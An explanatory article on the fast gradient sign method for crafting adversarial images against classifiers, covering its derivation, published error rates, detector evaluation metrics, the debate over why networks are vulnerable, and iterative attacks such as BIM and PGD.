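# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and its use in training detectors of adversarial examples

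## Classifiers, adversarial examples and detectors

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters a machine-learning classifier's input very slightly, in a calculated direction, so that the classifier is likely to misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as a fast replacement for an earlier method that needed a long numerical search for every image. Because FGSM needs little computation, researchers also use it to produce altered images in bulk for training detectors. A detector labels inputs as clean or adversarial to protect another model, called the protected classifier. Most of this research is on images, and papers often use the same test sets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, greyscale), CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

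### Scores, loss and the input gradient

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns a list of scores, one for each class. In most networks the last step is the softmax function, which turns the raw outputs (the logits) into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. If a digit classifier gives 0.90 to "7", 0.06 to "1" and the remaining 0.04 to the other digits, it predicts a 7. People often read the scores as probabilities, but a network can give a wrong answer a score close to 1.

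The loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the true label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the score on the true class. A score of 0.90 on the right digit gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.10 gives about 2.30.

Training and attacking use this same number in opposite directions. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems side by side. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adds a small change δ to the input x, whose true label is y, to raise it:

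$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \max_{\delta \text{ small}}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which has one entry per weight. FGSM uses the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per input feature. An MNIST digit has 784 features, and a 224 by 224 pixel photograph with three colour channels has 150,528. If the entry for a pixel value is +2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. If the entry is −2, lowering the value by 0.01 has the same effect. Backpropagation, which also computes the weight gradients during training, computes all the input entries in one forward and one backward pass. FGSM then keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every feature by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss.

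FGSM requires the network's weights, so it is a white-box attack. An attacker who can see only the network's outputs (the black-box case) needs another method, such as attacking their own model and hoping the altered image also fools the target.

### Adversarial examples

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is within a small distance of an ordinary input x but that the classifier labels differently. If the classifier was wrong about x, this definition could include an x′ that it labels correctly. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) avoids this problem by starting only from images that the classifier labels correctly. It also explains why the definition limits the distance. What a picture shows is a matter of human perception, which no program can check reliably, so researchers keep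 the change small and assume that the true label stays the same.

The original is the unmodified input. A successful adversarial example is a perturbed input that the protected classifier gets wrong although it got the original right, and the two together form a matched pair. A failed attack is a perturbed input that the classifier still gets right. Failed attacks can be common. When Xu and colleagues ran FGSM on 100 correctly classified images from each dataset, it succeeded on 99% of the ImageNet images and 85% of the CIFAR-10 images, but on only 46% of the MNIST digits.

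Christian Szegedy and colleagues first found such inputs for deep networks in 2013, by a slower route. They picked a wrong class t and searched for a perturbation r that made the following sum as small as possible, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1:

$$c\,\lVert r\rVert_2 + L(x+r,\, t)$$

The first term penalises large changes. The second is small only if the network gives a high score to the wrong class. The constant c balances the two terms. No single value of c guarantees a misclassification, so they had to repeat the search with different values until the label changed. They used L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. The attack worked on AlexNet, one of the leading image networks of the time. The altered ImageNet pictures looked identical to the originals, and networks with different architectures or training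 images often misclassified them too.

L-BFGS requires a lot of computation, which Goodfellow and colleagues blame for the lack of extensive experiments with training on adversarial examples up to that point. Xu and colleagues did not time L-BFGS, but they timed a later attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that also runs a full optimisation for each image. Its L∞ version took at least 211 seconds per ImageNet photograph on their machine, against 0.02 seconds for FGSM. At those rates, attacking 10,000 photographs for a labelled training set would take a little over three minutes with FGSM and more than three weeks with the optimisation attack.

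### Epsilon and pixel scales

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. FGSM uses the L∞ norm, or max norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single feature. A perturbation of (0.03, −0.03, 0.01) has an L∞ norm of 0.03. Epsilon (ε) is the largest norm the attacker is allowed, so an L∞ attack can change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Two other common norms are L2, the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L0, the number of features changed. Values of ε in different norms are not interchangeable, because different norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. For example, changing all 150,528 features of a photograph by 0.031 gives an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 12, while switching one feature from its minimum to its maximum gives 1 in both norms.

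The scale of the pixels matters just as much. An ordinary digital image stores each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most networks work with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Dividing by 255 converts the first to the second:

- one step on the 8-bit scale is 1/255, or about 0.004
- 8/255 is about 0.031
- 16/255 is about 0.063

Budgets for photographs are usually a few steps. *VoteAlign* (2026), which describes a detector for the image classifier CLIP, uses 3/255, or about 0.012, in its tests. MNIST budgets are larger, commonly 0.25 or 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, because the digits are close to pure black and white and stay legible under larger changes.

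Some networks use neither scale, so an ε given without its scale can mislead. The best-known FGSM image, a panda that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon, has an ε of 0.007. That would be nearly two 8-bit steps on a 0-to-1 scale, but Goodfellow and colleagues state that it corresponds to one step after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers.

Perturbations of the same norm can differ greatly in their effect on a model. The benchmark *RAID* (2025) shows this for a separate task, telling AI-generated images from real ones. Gaussian noise reduced the models' ability to rank the two kinds of image by 9.8% to 15.9%, while perturbations calculated to mislead the models, with the same L∞ norm, reduced it by 64.8% to 86.8%.

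### Making the classifier robust, or adding a detector

One defense against attacks is to make the classifier itself robust, so that it still labels perturbed inputs correctly. The main technique is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples while training the classifier and includes them in the training data with their true labels. This changes the protected model and requires a good deal of computation.

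The other response leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, which only has to refuse an attacked image, not classify it correctly. This is useful when there is a fallback for refused inputs. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that flies back to base when it meets a suspicious input. They add that an online service could identify and exclude clients who send attacks, perhaps even before those clients find an input that works. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) likewise assumes that the provider has a fallback, in settings such as content moderation and access control. Its method catches nearly all attacks within a limited L2 budget but misses some when the attacker has a larger one.

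Refusing sounds much easier than classifying, and many researchers took it to be. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is at most a factor of two in ε, if computing time is no object. He treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either names a class or rejects. The system is robust at distance ε on an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives that same correct label or rejects. (Rejecting the clean x counts as an error, or a system that refused everything would pass.)

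Tramèr shows how to turn any such system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. Given an attacked image at most ε/2 from its original, the new classifier uses the system's label if there is one. If the system rejects the image, the new classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and uses that image's label. At least one exists, since the original is in range and the system labels it correctly. Any other accepted image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the system never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the new classifier's label is always right. The search is intractable for a deep network, so the proof doesn't give a practical classifier.

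The theorem can be used to judge claims about detectors. Tramèr took 14 published detectors and compared the robustness each one claimed at ε with the best that robust classifiers had reached at ε/2. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any in existence. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2018, for example, claimed at least 81% at 20/255, when the best classifier reached 59% at 10/255. These claims could still be true if slow classifiers can be more robust than fast ones, because the implied classifier would be extremely slow. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out, but the evidence he cites suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of training data rather than computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% at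 8/255 and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

The likelier explanation for the 12 results is that most of the detectors had been tested only against static attacks, which target the protected classifier and ignore the detector. An adaptive attack, made by someone who knows about the detector and takes it into account, is a much harder test.

### Scoring a detector

A detector usually returns a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which an input counts as adversarial. Suppose that a test uses 1,000 clean images and 1,000 perturbed ones, and that 800 of the perturbed images are successful adversarial examples. With invented counts, the result might look like this:

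| Input | Number | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Successful adversarial examples | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Failed attacks | 200 | 60 | 140 |

The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, here 720 out of 800, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Both figures leave out the failed attacks. With the same detector, counting failed attacks as adversarial inputs lowers the true-positive rate to 78%, and counting them as clean raises the false-positive rate to about 9%.

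Xu and colleagues distinguish successful adversarial examples, failed attacks and legitimate images because flagging a failed attack can give early warning of an attacker, whereas flagging a legitimate image is never desirable. Their ImageNet detector flagged 86% of successful adversarial examples, 25% of failed attacks and 8% of legitimate images.

The false-positive rate matters more in real use than in a balanced test, because most real inputs are harmless. Suppose the invented detector receives a million images, of which 1,000 are successful attacks. It catches 900 of the attacks and raises 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. If its false-positive rate were 0.001 and it still caught 900 attacks, it would raise 999 false alarms. The target in the *VoteAlign* tests is also 0.001. Measuring a rate this low requires many clean images, because 1,000 would produce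 only about one false alarm, too few to estimate the rate reliably. The tests use 50,000 clean images to set the threshold and another 100,000 to check it.

Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Plotting the first against the second for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, the ROC-AUC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores above a random clean one. If three clean inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and three adversarial inputs score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the adversarial score is higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

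ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require agreeing on a threshold. It is the primary metric in *GraphRectify* (2026), a study of transferring detectors from one network to another, which also tracks the classifier's accuracy on clean and attacked images to confirm that the attacks work. But ROC-AUC averages over thresholds that no operator would choose, and Tramèr excluded detectors reported with only a single AUC because he could derive no useful bound on robustness from it. If a detector scores every attack above 99% of clean images but below the other 1%, its ROC-AUC is 0.99. Yet at a false-positive rate of 0.001 it detects no attacks, because any threshold high enough to pass 99.9% of clean images also passes every attack. The *VoteAlign* tests avoid this problem by measuring the area only over false-positive rates from 0 to 0.001.

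## The 2014 experiments that introduced the method

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM in 2014 from their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that networks behave too much like linear models, and that a linear model with many inputs is easy to mislead. A 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that deep networks are vulnerable because they are so non-linear (Szegedy co-wrote both papers). If the linear explanation is right, an attacker can treat the network as linear near an image and calculate the most damaging perturbation directly, without a long search.

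### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its score is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Adding a perturbation η to x changes the score by w·η, the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. If no feature may change by more than ε, the largest value each product can reach is ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches it by setting ηᵢ to ε·sign(wᵢ). To lower the score instead, the attacker reverses every sign. Over n features the total change is

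$$w\cdot\eta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon m n$$

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

The L∞ norm of this perturbation is ε for any number of features n, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to n if m stays the same. For example, if m is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the score can move by about 0.8 for an MNIST digit with 784 features and by about 150 for a photograph with 150,528 features.

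Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has size m and the attacker adds ε or −ε to each feature at random, the score typically changes by about εm√n. The calculated perturbation changes it √n times as much, or 28 times for the digit and 388 times for the photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues tied this to the precision of digital images. An 8-bit file can't record differences smaller than one step, so they should not change a sensible classifier's answer, but they can change the answer of a linear classifier with enough inputs.

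### Deriving the sign step

A deep network is not linear, but near any given input a linear function approximates its loss. Writing J for the loss and g for its gradient with respect to the input, the first-order approximation is

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \;\approx\; J(\theta, x, y) + \eta\cdot g, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on η, so the attacker only has to make η·g as large as possible while keeping every ηᵢ between −ε and ε. Since the limit applies to each feature separately, the problem splits into n small problems, one per feature. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Putting the choices together gives FGSM:

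$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

To first order, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The size of an entry therefore affects how much the loss rises, but not how far the corresponding feature moves.

The method uses the sign function because of the L∞ limit. The permitted perturbations form a box with sides of length 2ε, and a linear function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule, under which the best perturbation depends on the norm. Under an L2 limit, for example, the permitted region is a ball and the best perturbation points along the gradient, so features with large gradients change most.

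### A worked example

Take a logistic regression classifier with four features, weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2) and b = 0. It predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The original is x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), and its true class is positive. Its score is

$$2(0.5) - 1(0.4) + 3(0.3) - 2(0.6) = 0.3$$

so the classifier is right, though only narrowly. The logistic function converts the score into a probability of 0.574 for the positive class, and the loss is 0.554.

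For a positive example, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.574)w, or about (−0.85, 0.43, −1.28, 0.85). FGSM keeps only the signs, (−1, +1, −1, +1). At ε = 0.1 the perturbed input is (0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7), and its score is

$$2(0.4) - 1(0.5) + 3(0.2) - 2(0.7) = -0.5$$

The classifier now predicts the negative class, so the attack has succeeded. The score fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values (2 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 8).

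At ε = 0.03 the score falls by only 0.24, to 0.06, and the attack fails. The attack succeeds once 8ε exceeds 0.3, so the threshold is 0.3/8 = 0.0375.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other perturbation within the same ε lowers the score further. The first-order estimate of the loss is still approximate, giving a rise from 0.554 to 0.895 at ε = 0.1, when the loss actually rises to 0.974. But the loss always rises as the score falls, so its curvature doesn't affect which direction is best, although it can in a deep network.

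In the same example, changing each of the four features by 0.1 with a randomly chosen sign would push the score below zero in only four of the 16 possible combinations.

### The algorithm

A PyTorch tutorial, Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, turns the formula into a procedure that also sorts the results:

1. Run the classifier on the original x. If the prediction is already wrong, skip this image.
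2. Compute the loss against the true label y.
3. Backpropagate to the input to obtain the gradient.
4. Add ε times the sign of the gradient to x.
5. Clip every value to the valid range, here 0 to 1.
6. Run the classifier on the result. A wrong prediction means a successful adversarial example, and a right one means a failed attack.

Clipping keeps the result a valid image, but some pixels then change by less than ε. The background of an MNIST digit is black, so its pixels already have the minimum value, 0. If the gradient step would lower a background pixel, that pixel stays at 0.

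The network in the tutorial takes pixel values that have been normalized by subtracting 0.1307 and then dividing by 0.3081. The code therefore converts each image back to the 0-to-1 scale before adding the perturbation, then normalizes it again. An easy mistake is to add 0.25 directly to the normalized values, which would change each pixel by only 0.077 on the original scale.

Inkawhich ran the procedure on the 10,000 MNIST test images with a small convolutional network. The tutorial reports the number still classified correctly at each ε. Because it skips the 127 images that the network got wrong from the start, the number of successful attacks follows by subtraction:

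| ε (0-to-1 scale) | Correct out of 10,000 | Successful adversarial examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,873 | – | – |
| 0.05 | 9,630 | 243 | 2.5% |
| 0.10 | 9,059 | 814 | 8.2% |
| 0.15 | 7,793 | 2,080 | 21.1% |
| 0.20 | 5,579 | 4,294 | 43.5% |
| 0.25 | 3,254 | 6,619 | 67.0% |
| 0.30 | 1,654 | 8,219 | 83.2% |

The third column shows how many matched pairs are available for a detector's training set. The same 10,000 images yield ten times as many pairs at a perturbation size of 0.30 as at 0.10. But the changes become noticeable at about 0.15 and are obvious at 0.30, although people can still read the digits.

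Many researchers use a software library instead of writing the attack themselves. CleverHans, an early library, makes clipping optional (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*), so two experiments with the same ε may have used slightly different attacks. The report also prints the FGSM formula without the sign function. Taken literally, that formula describes a plain gradient step, in which ε alone does not determine how far each pixel moves.

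### Choosing the wrong class

The formula above gives an untargeted attack. It raises the loss on the true class without controlling which class wins instead. An attacker who wants a particular class t computes the loss against t and takes a step that lowers it:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

The targeted and untargeted attacks are identical when there are only two classes, since lowering one class's score raises the other's. They usually differ when there are more classes, and the targeted attack is harder because the target class must score higher than every other class, not just the true one.

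In their appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise instead of a picture and took a targeted step towards a chosen class. They wanted images that show nothing but that a CIFAR-10 network assigns to that class with at least 50% confidence. Their formula uses the plain gradient, but the caption to the resulting pictures describes a gradient-sign step. One step worked every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class, and 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes. They warned that the success rate might fall with more classes, because a step towards one class can also raise the score of another.

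### Error rates under attack

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the attack on GoogLeNet with a single photograph, the panda, at an ε of 0.007. They measured error rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
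| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A shallow softmax classifier has a single layer of weights. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit computes several linear functions and outputs the largest. The logistic regression model is the cleanest case because FGSM is exact for it. Its error on the same digits before the attack was 1.6%.

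The two values of ε are on different scales. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, but preprocessing had left the CIFAR-10 values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. An ε of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

Because the maxout networks had high confidence in their wrong answers, a detector could not rely on flagging low scores to find attacked images. A radial basis function (RBF) network has low confidence when an attack misleads it, because its units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. Its confidence averaged 60.6% on clean test images and 1.2% on the attacked images it misclassified. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper ones resulted in high training error.

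Two other defences failed. One was a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, and so might have distinguished attacked digits from real ones. Its error rose from 0.88% on clean digits to 97.5% at an ε of 0.25. The other was an ensemble of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points. It misclassified 91.1% of the images when the attack targeted all twelve networks together, and 87.9% when the attack used the gradient of only one.

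### Noise and adversarial training

The same paper used FGSM to train more robust classifiers. At each training step, Goodfellow and colleagues generated new adversarial examples against the current weights and minimised the average of the clean loss and the loss under attack:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,J\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

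Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, to first order, this is the same as adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is ε/2 times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries, so training favours networks whose loss changes little when the pixels change.

Adversarial training cut an MNIST maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the attacked images it misclassified. The 17.9% error rate applies only to single-step attacks, and attacks that repeat small steps are much harder to resist.

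Adversarial training also reduced the error on ordinary test digits, at first from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% over five runs with adversarial training, but without it the network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%.

To test whether random noise of the same size would work as well, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, and another on digits with a random value between −ε and ε added to each pixel. When they attacked the networks with FGSM, the error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, so training on random noise gave almost no protection. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since random noise barely changes the score and so few training examples were difficult. The control compared ways of training a classifier, so it doesn't show whether a detector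 trained on FGSM images can distinguish them from images with random noise.

Adversarial examples made against one network also caused errors in the other. Images made against the ordinary network produced a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, and images made against the adversarially trained network produced a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because they are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easy to train. For instance, the common rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

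FGSM's success with very small steps would be weak evidence that classifiers behave linearly. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so a small enough step along the gradient's signs will raise the loss of any differentiable classifier with a non-zero gradient. Its success at an ε of 0.25 is stronger evidence. For one image of a 4, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots the ten logits against ε, the size of the step in the FGSM direction. The logits follow nearly straight segments, and the wrong predictions persist over a wide range of ε. This counts against the suggestion of Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are scattered through the input space in tiny pockets, like the rational numbers among the reals.

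The linear view also suggests why an image made to fool one network often fools another. If both networks have learned roughly the same linear function from the same task, the same perturbation will mislead both in the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested this by making adversarial examples against a maxout network and showing them to a shallow softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

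The theory predicts the gap between the two. However, some agreement would occur even without shared linearity, because certain digits look alike and a distorted 4 is more likely to be mistaken for a 9 than for a 0. The paper claims only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the shared mistakes.

### Tanay and Griffin's objection

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) accepted that the attack works but rejected the explanation for it. They objected mainly to the claim that the attack becomes more effective as the number of dimensions, n, increases. They pointed out that the effect of the perturbation grows with n, but so does the score it has to overcome.

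In the four-feature example above, copying each feature a hundred times with the same weight makes the perturbation lower the score by 800ε instead of 8ε. It also raises the original score from 0.3 to 30, so the threshold stays at 30/800 = 0.0375.

They tested the idea on MNIST 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of features by 51. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier designed to leave as wide a gap as possible between the two classes. Both SVMs had a 2.7% error rate. Causing the SVMs to misclassify 99% of the test digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

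They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels on the right equally. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the black half past mid-grey (ε = 0.5), and by then a person would also hesitate about the class. The images have 10,000 features and the classifier is linear, so linearity in many dimensions isn't sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

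The perturbations also look different. Those that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s are visible and resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise. Tanay and Griffin therefore doubted that the two kinds have the same cause.

Their alternative starts from the fact that real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. The images are like points on a nearly flat sheet, with the classifier's boundary cutting through it. Tilting the boundary until it lies almost parallel to the sheet leaves nearly all the points on the same side as before, so accuracy barely changes. But every point is now close to the boundary, and a small step off the sheet crosses it. In one of their calculations, the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, and tilting the boundary from 10%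 to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the points.

They attributed the tilt to overfitting. A classifier can fit a few awkward training images by exploiting directions in which the data hardly vary. Regularisation, which penalises overly complicated solutions, should therefore limit the tilt. In their MNIST experiments, the angle between the SVM's weights and the line joining the two class averages was about 5% of a right angle under the strongest regularisation and 92% under weak regularisation. Weak regularisation also produced adversarial examples that were closer to their originals. These looked noisy, like those that fool GoogLeNet, even though the classifiers were linear.

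This is good evidence about linear classifiers. The extension to deep networks was a hypothesis, and Tanay and Griffin said nobody yet knew how to regularise deep networks effectively.

### Where the dispute stands

Later work has corrected the 2014 arithmetic without discarding it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues agree that damage doesn't grow in proportion to n, because the average weight m does not stay the same. Standard practice is to start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, so that its output stays about the same size. Typical weights then shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and the effect of the perturbation becomes

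$$\varepsilon \cdot n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

With the usual starting weights, a network's output stays about the same size as its input grows, so larger inputs are easier to attack. In the copied example, however, the score becomes a hundred times larger because the weights are copied along with the features.

Their proof covers a wide class of networks, but only before training. To test whether the effect persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels and trained a new convolutional network at each size. The sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's components grew in proportion to √n, and the networks became more vulnerable.

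This appears to contradict the MNIST test, which also used enlarged images. Regularisation may explain the difference. Tanay and Griffin used a regularised SVM, which learned the same smooth pattern of weights at both sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the dependence on image size weakens with stronger regularisation and eventually disappears. They concluded that current networks have too much freedom in their gradients, which is similar to the idea of a boundary that is free to tilt.

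Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, though. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one gradient step, only about 1/√n as long as the input, is enough to change the output's sign in certain networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so they cannot have overfitted. The proof uses the plain gradient, not its sign. Because a random network's labels mean nothing, the proof demonstrates extreme sensitivity rather than mistakes.

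The best recent test of image size uses real detail instead of copied pixels. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced three sets of high-resolution pictures to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks on them. They then measured the mean squared change per pixel that an iterative attack needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As the size rose from 64 to 400, this figure for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated images. The √n rule predicts a factor of about 39. A smaller drop is not surprising, because most of these networks were adversarially trained, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found to weaken the effect. Whether the cause lies in the images or in the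 networks remains open.

Later work supports the claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which would be unlikely if adversarial examples sat in isolated pockets.

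Their other main finding was that adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, as well as moving them further from the images as expected. If the problem were that networks are "too linear", one might expect robust networks to have more curved boundaries. The finding doesn't undermine the derivation of FGSM, which depends on how steeply the loss rises near an image and not on the shape of the boundary, since a flat boundary can be near or far. But it does suggest that the remedy isn't simply to make networks less linear. Paiton and colleagues leave the connection with overfitting to future work, so their measurements don't settle whether Tanay and Griffin were right about deep networks.

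Newer explanations give a different cause for adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while the natural images of a class vary in only about 20. A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost any image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, as this explanation predicts, but the correlation doesn't establish that lower dimensionality causes robustness.

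Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. They propose that networks represent more features than they have room for, so the features overlap and a small change to one disturbs others. In small artificial models, changing the amount of overlap changed the robustness, and adversarial training changed the overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they tested only whether adversarial training affects the overlap, so the evidence that overlap causes vulnerability comes from the small models.

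## Where a single gradient step falls short

The derivation of FGSM assumes that the loss stays close to linear over the whole distance ε. From 2016 onwards, researchers compared FGSM with attacks that recompute the gradient as they go, and found that the single step misses many adversarial examples. They also found that a network trained on FGSM images can learn to make the single step fail without becoming robust to stronger attacks.

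### BIM and PGD

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats a small FGSM step and keeps the image within the budget after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the procedure:

1. Begin with the original x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every feature by a small amount α along the sign of its gradient entry.
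4. Clip every feature to within ε of its original value, and to the valid pixel range.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

In symbols, where the clipping function does the work of step 4:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

FGSM is equivalent to the iterative method with a single step whose size α equals the maximum perturbation ε. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and took 20 steps at ε = 16, four more than a feature needs to reach the edge of its permitted range. This requires 20 times as many gradient computations as FGSM, but later steps can reverse some of the earlier changes to a feature.

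Projected gradient descent (PGD), an older optimisation technique, moves along the gradient and, if the result leaves the permitted region, replaces it with the nearest permitted point. Under an L∞ limit, that replacement is the clipping in step 4, so BIM and PGD share the same update, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes. They usually differ in where they start. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from a random point within ε of the original, and in their hardest MNIST tests they restarted it 20 times per image. They used 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST at ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, they used steps of size 2, with seven steps in training and up to 20 in testing.

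Mądry and colleagues tested the strength of these attacks by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Rare, isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist, but the results are a good reason to treat PGD as the standard test and FGSM as a weaker one.

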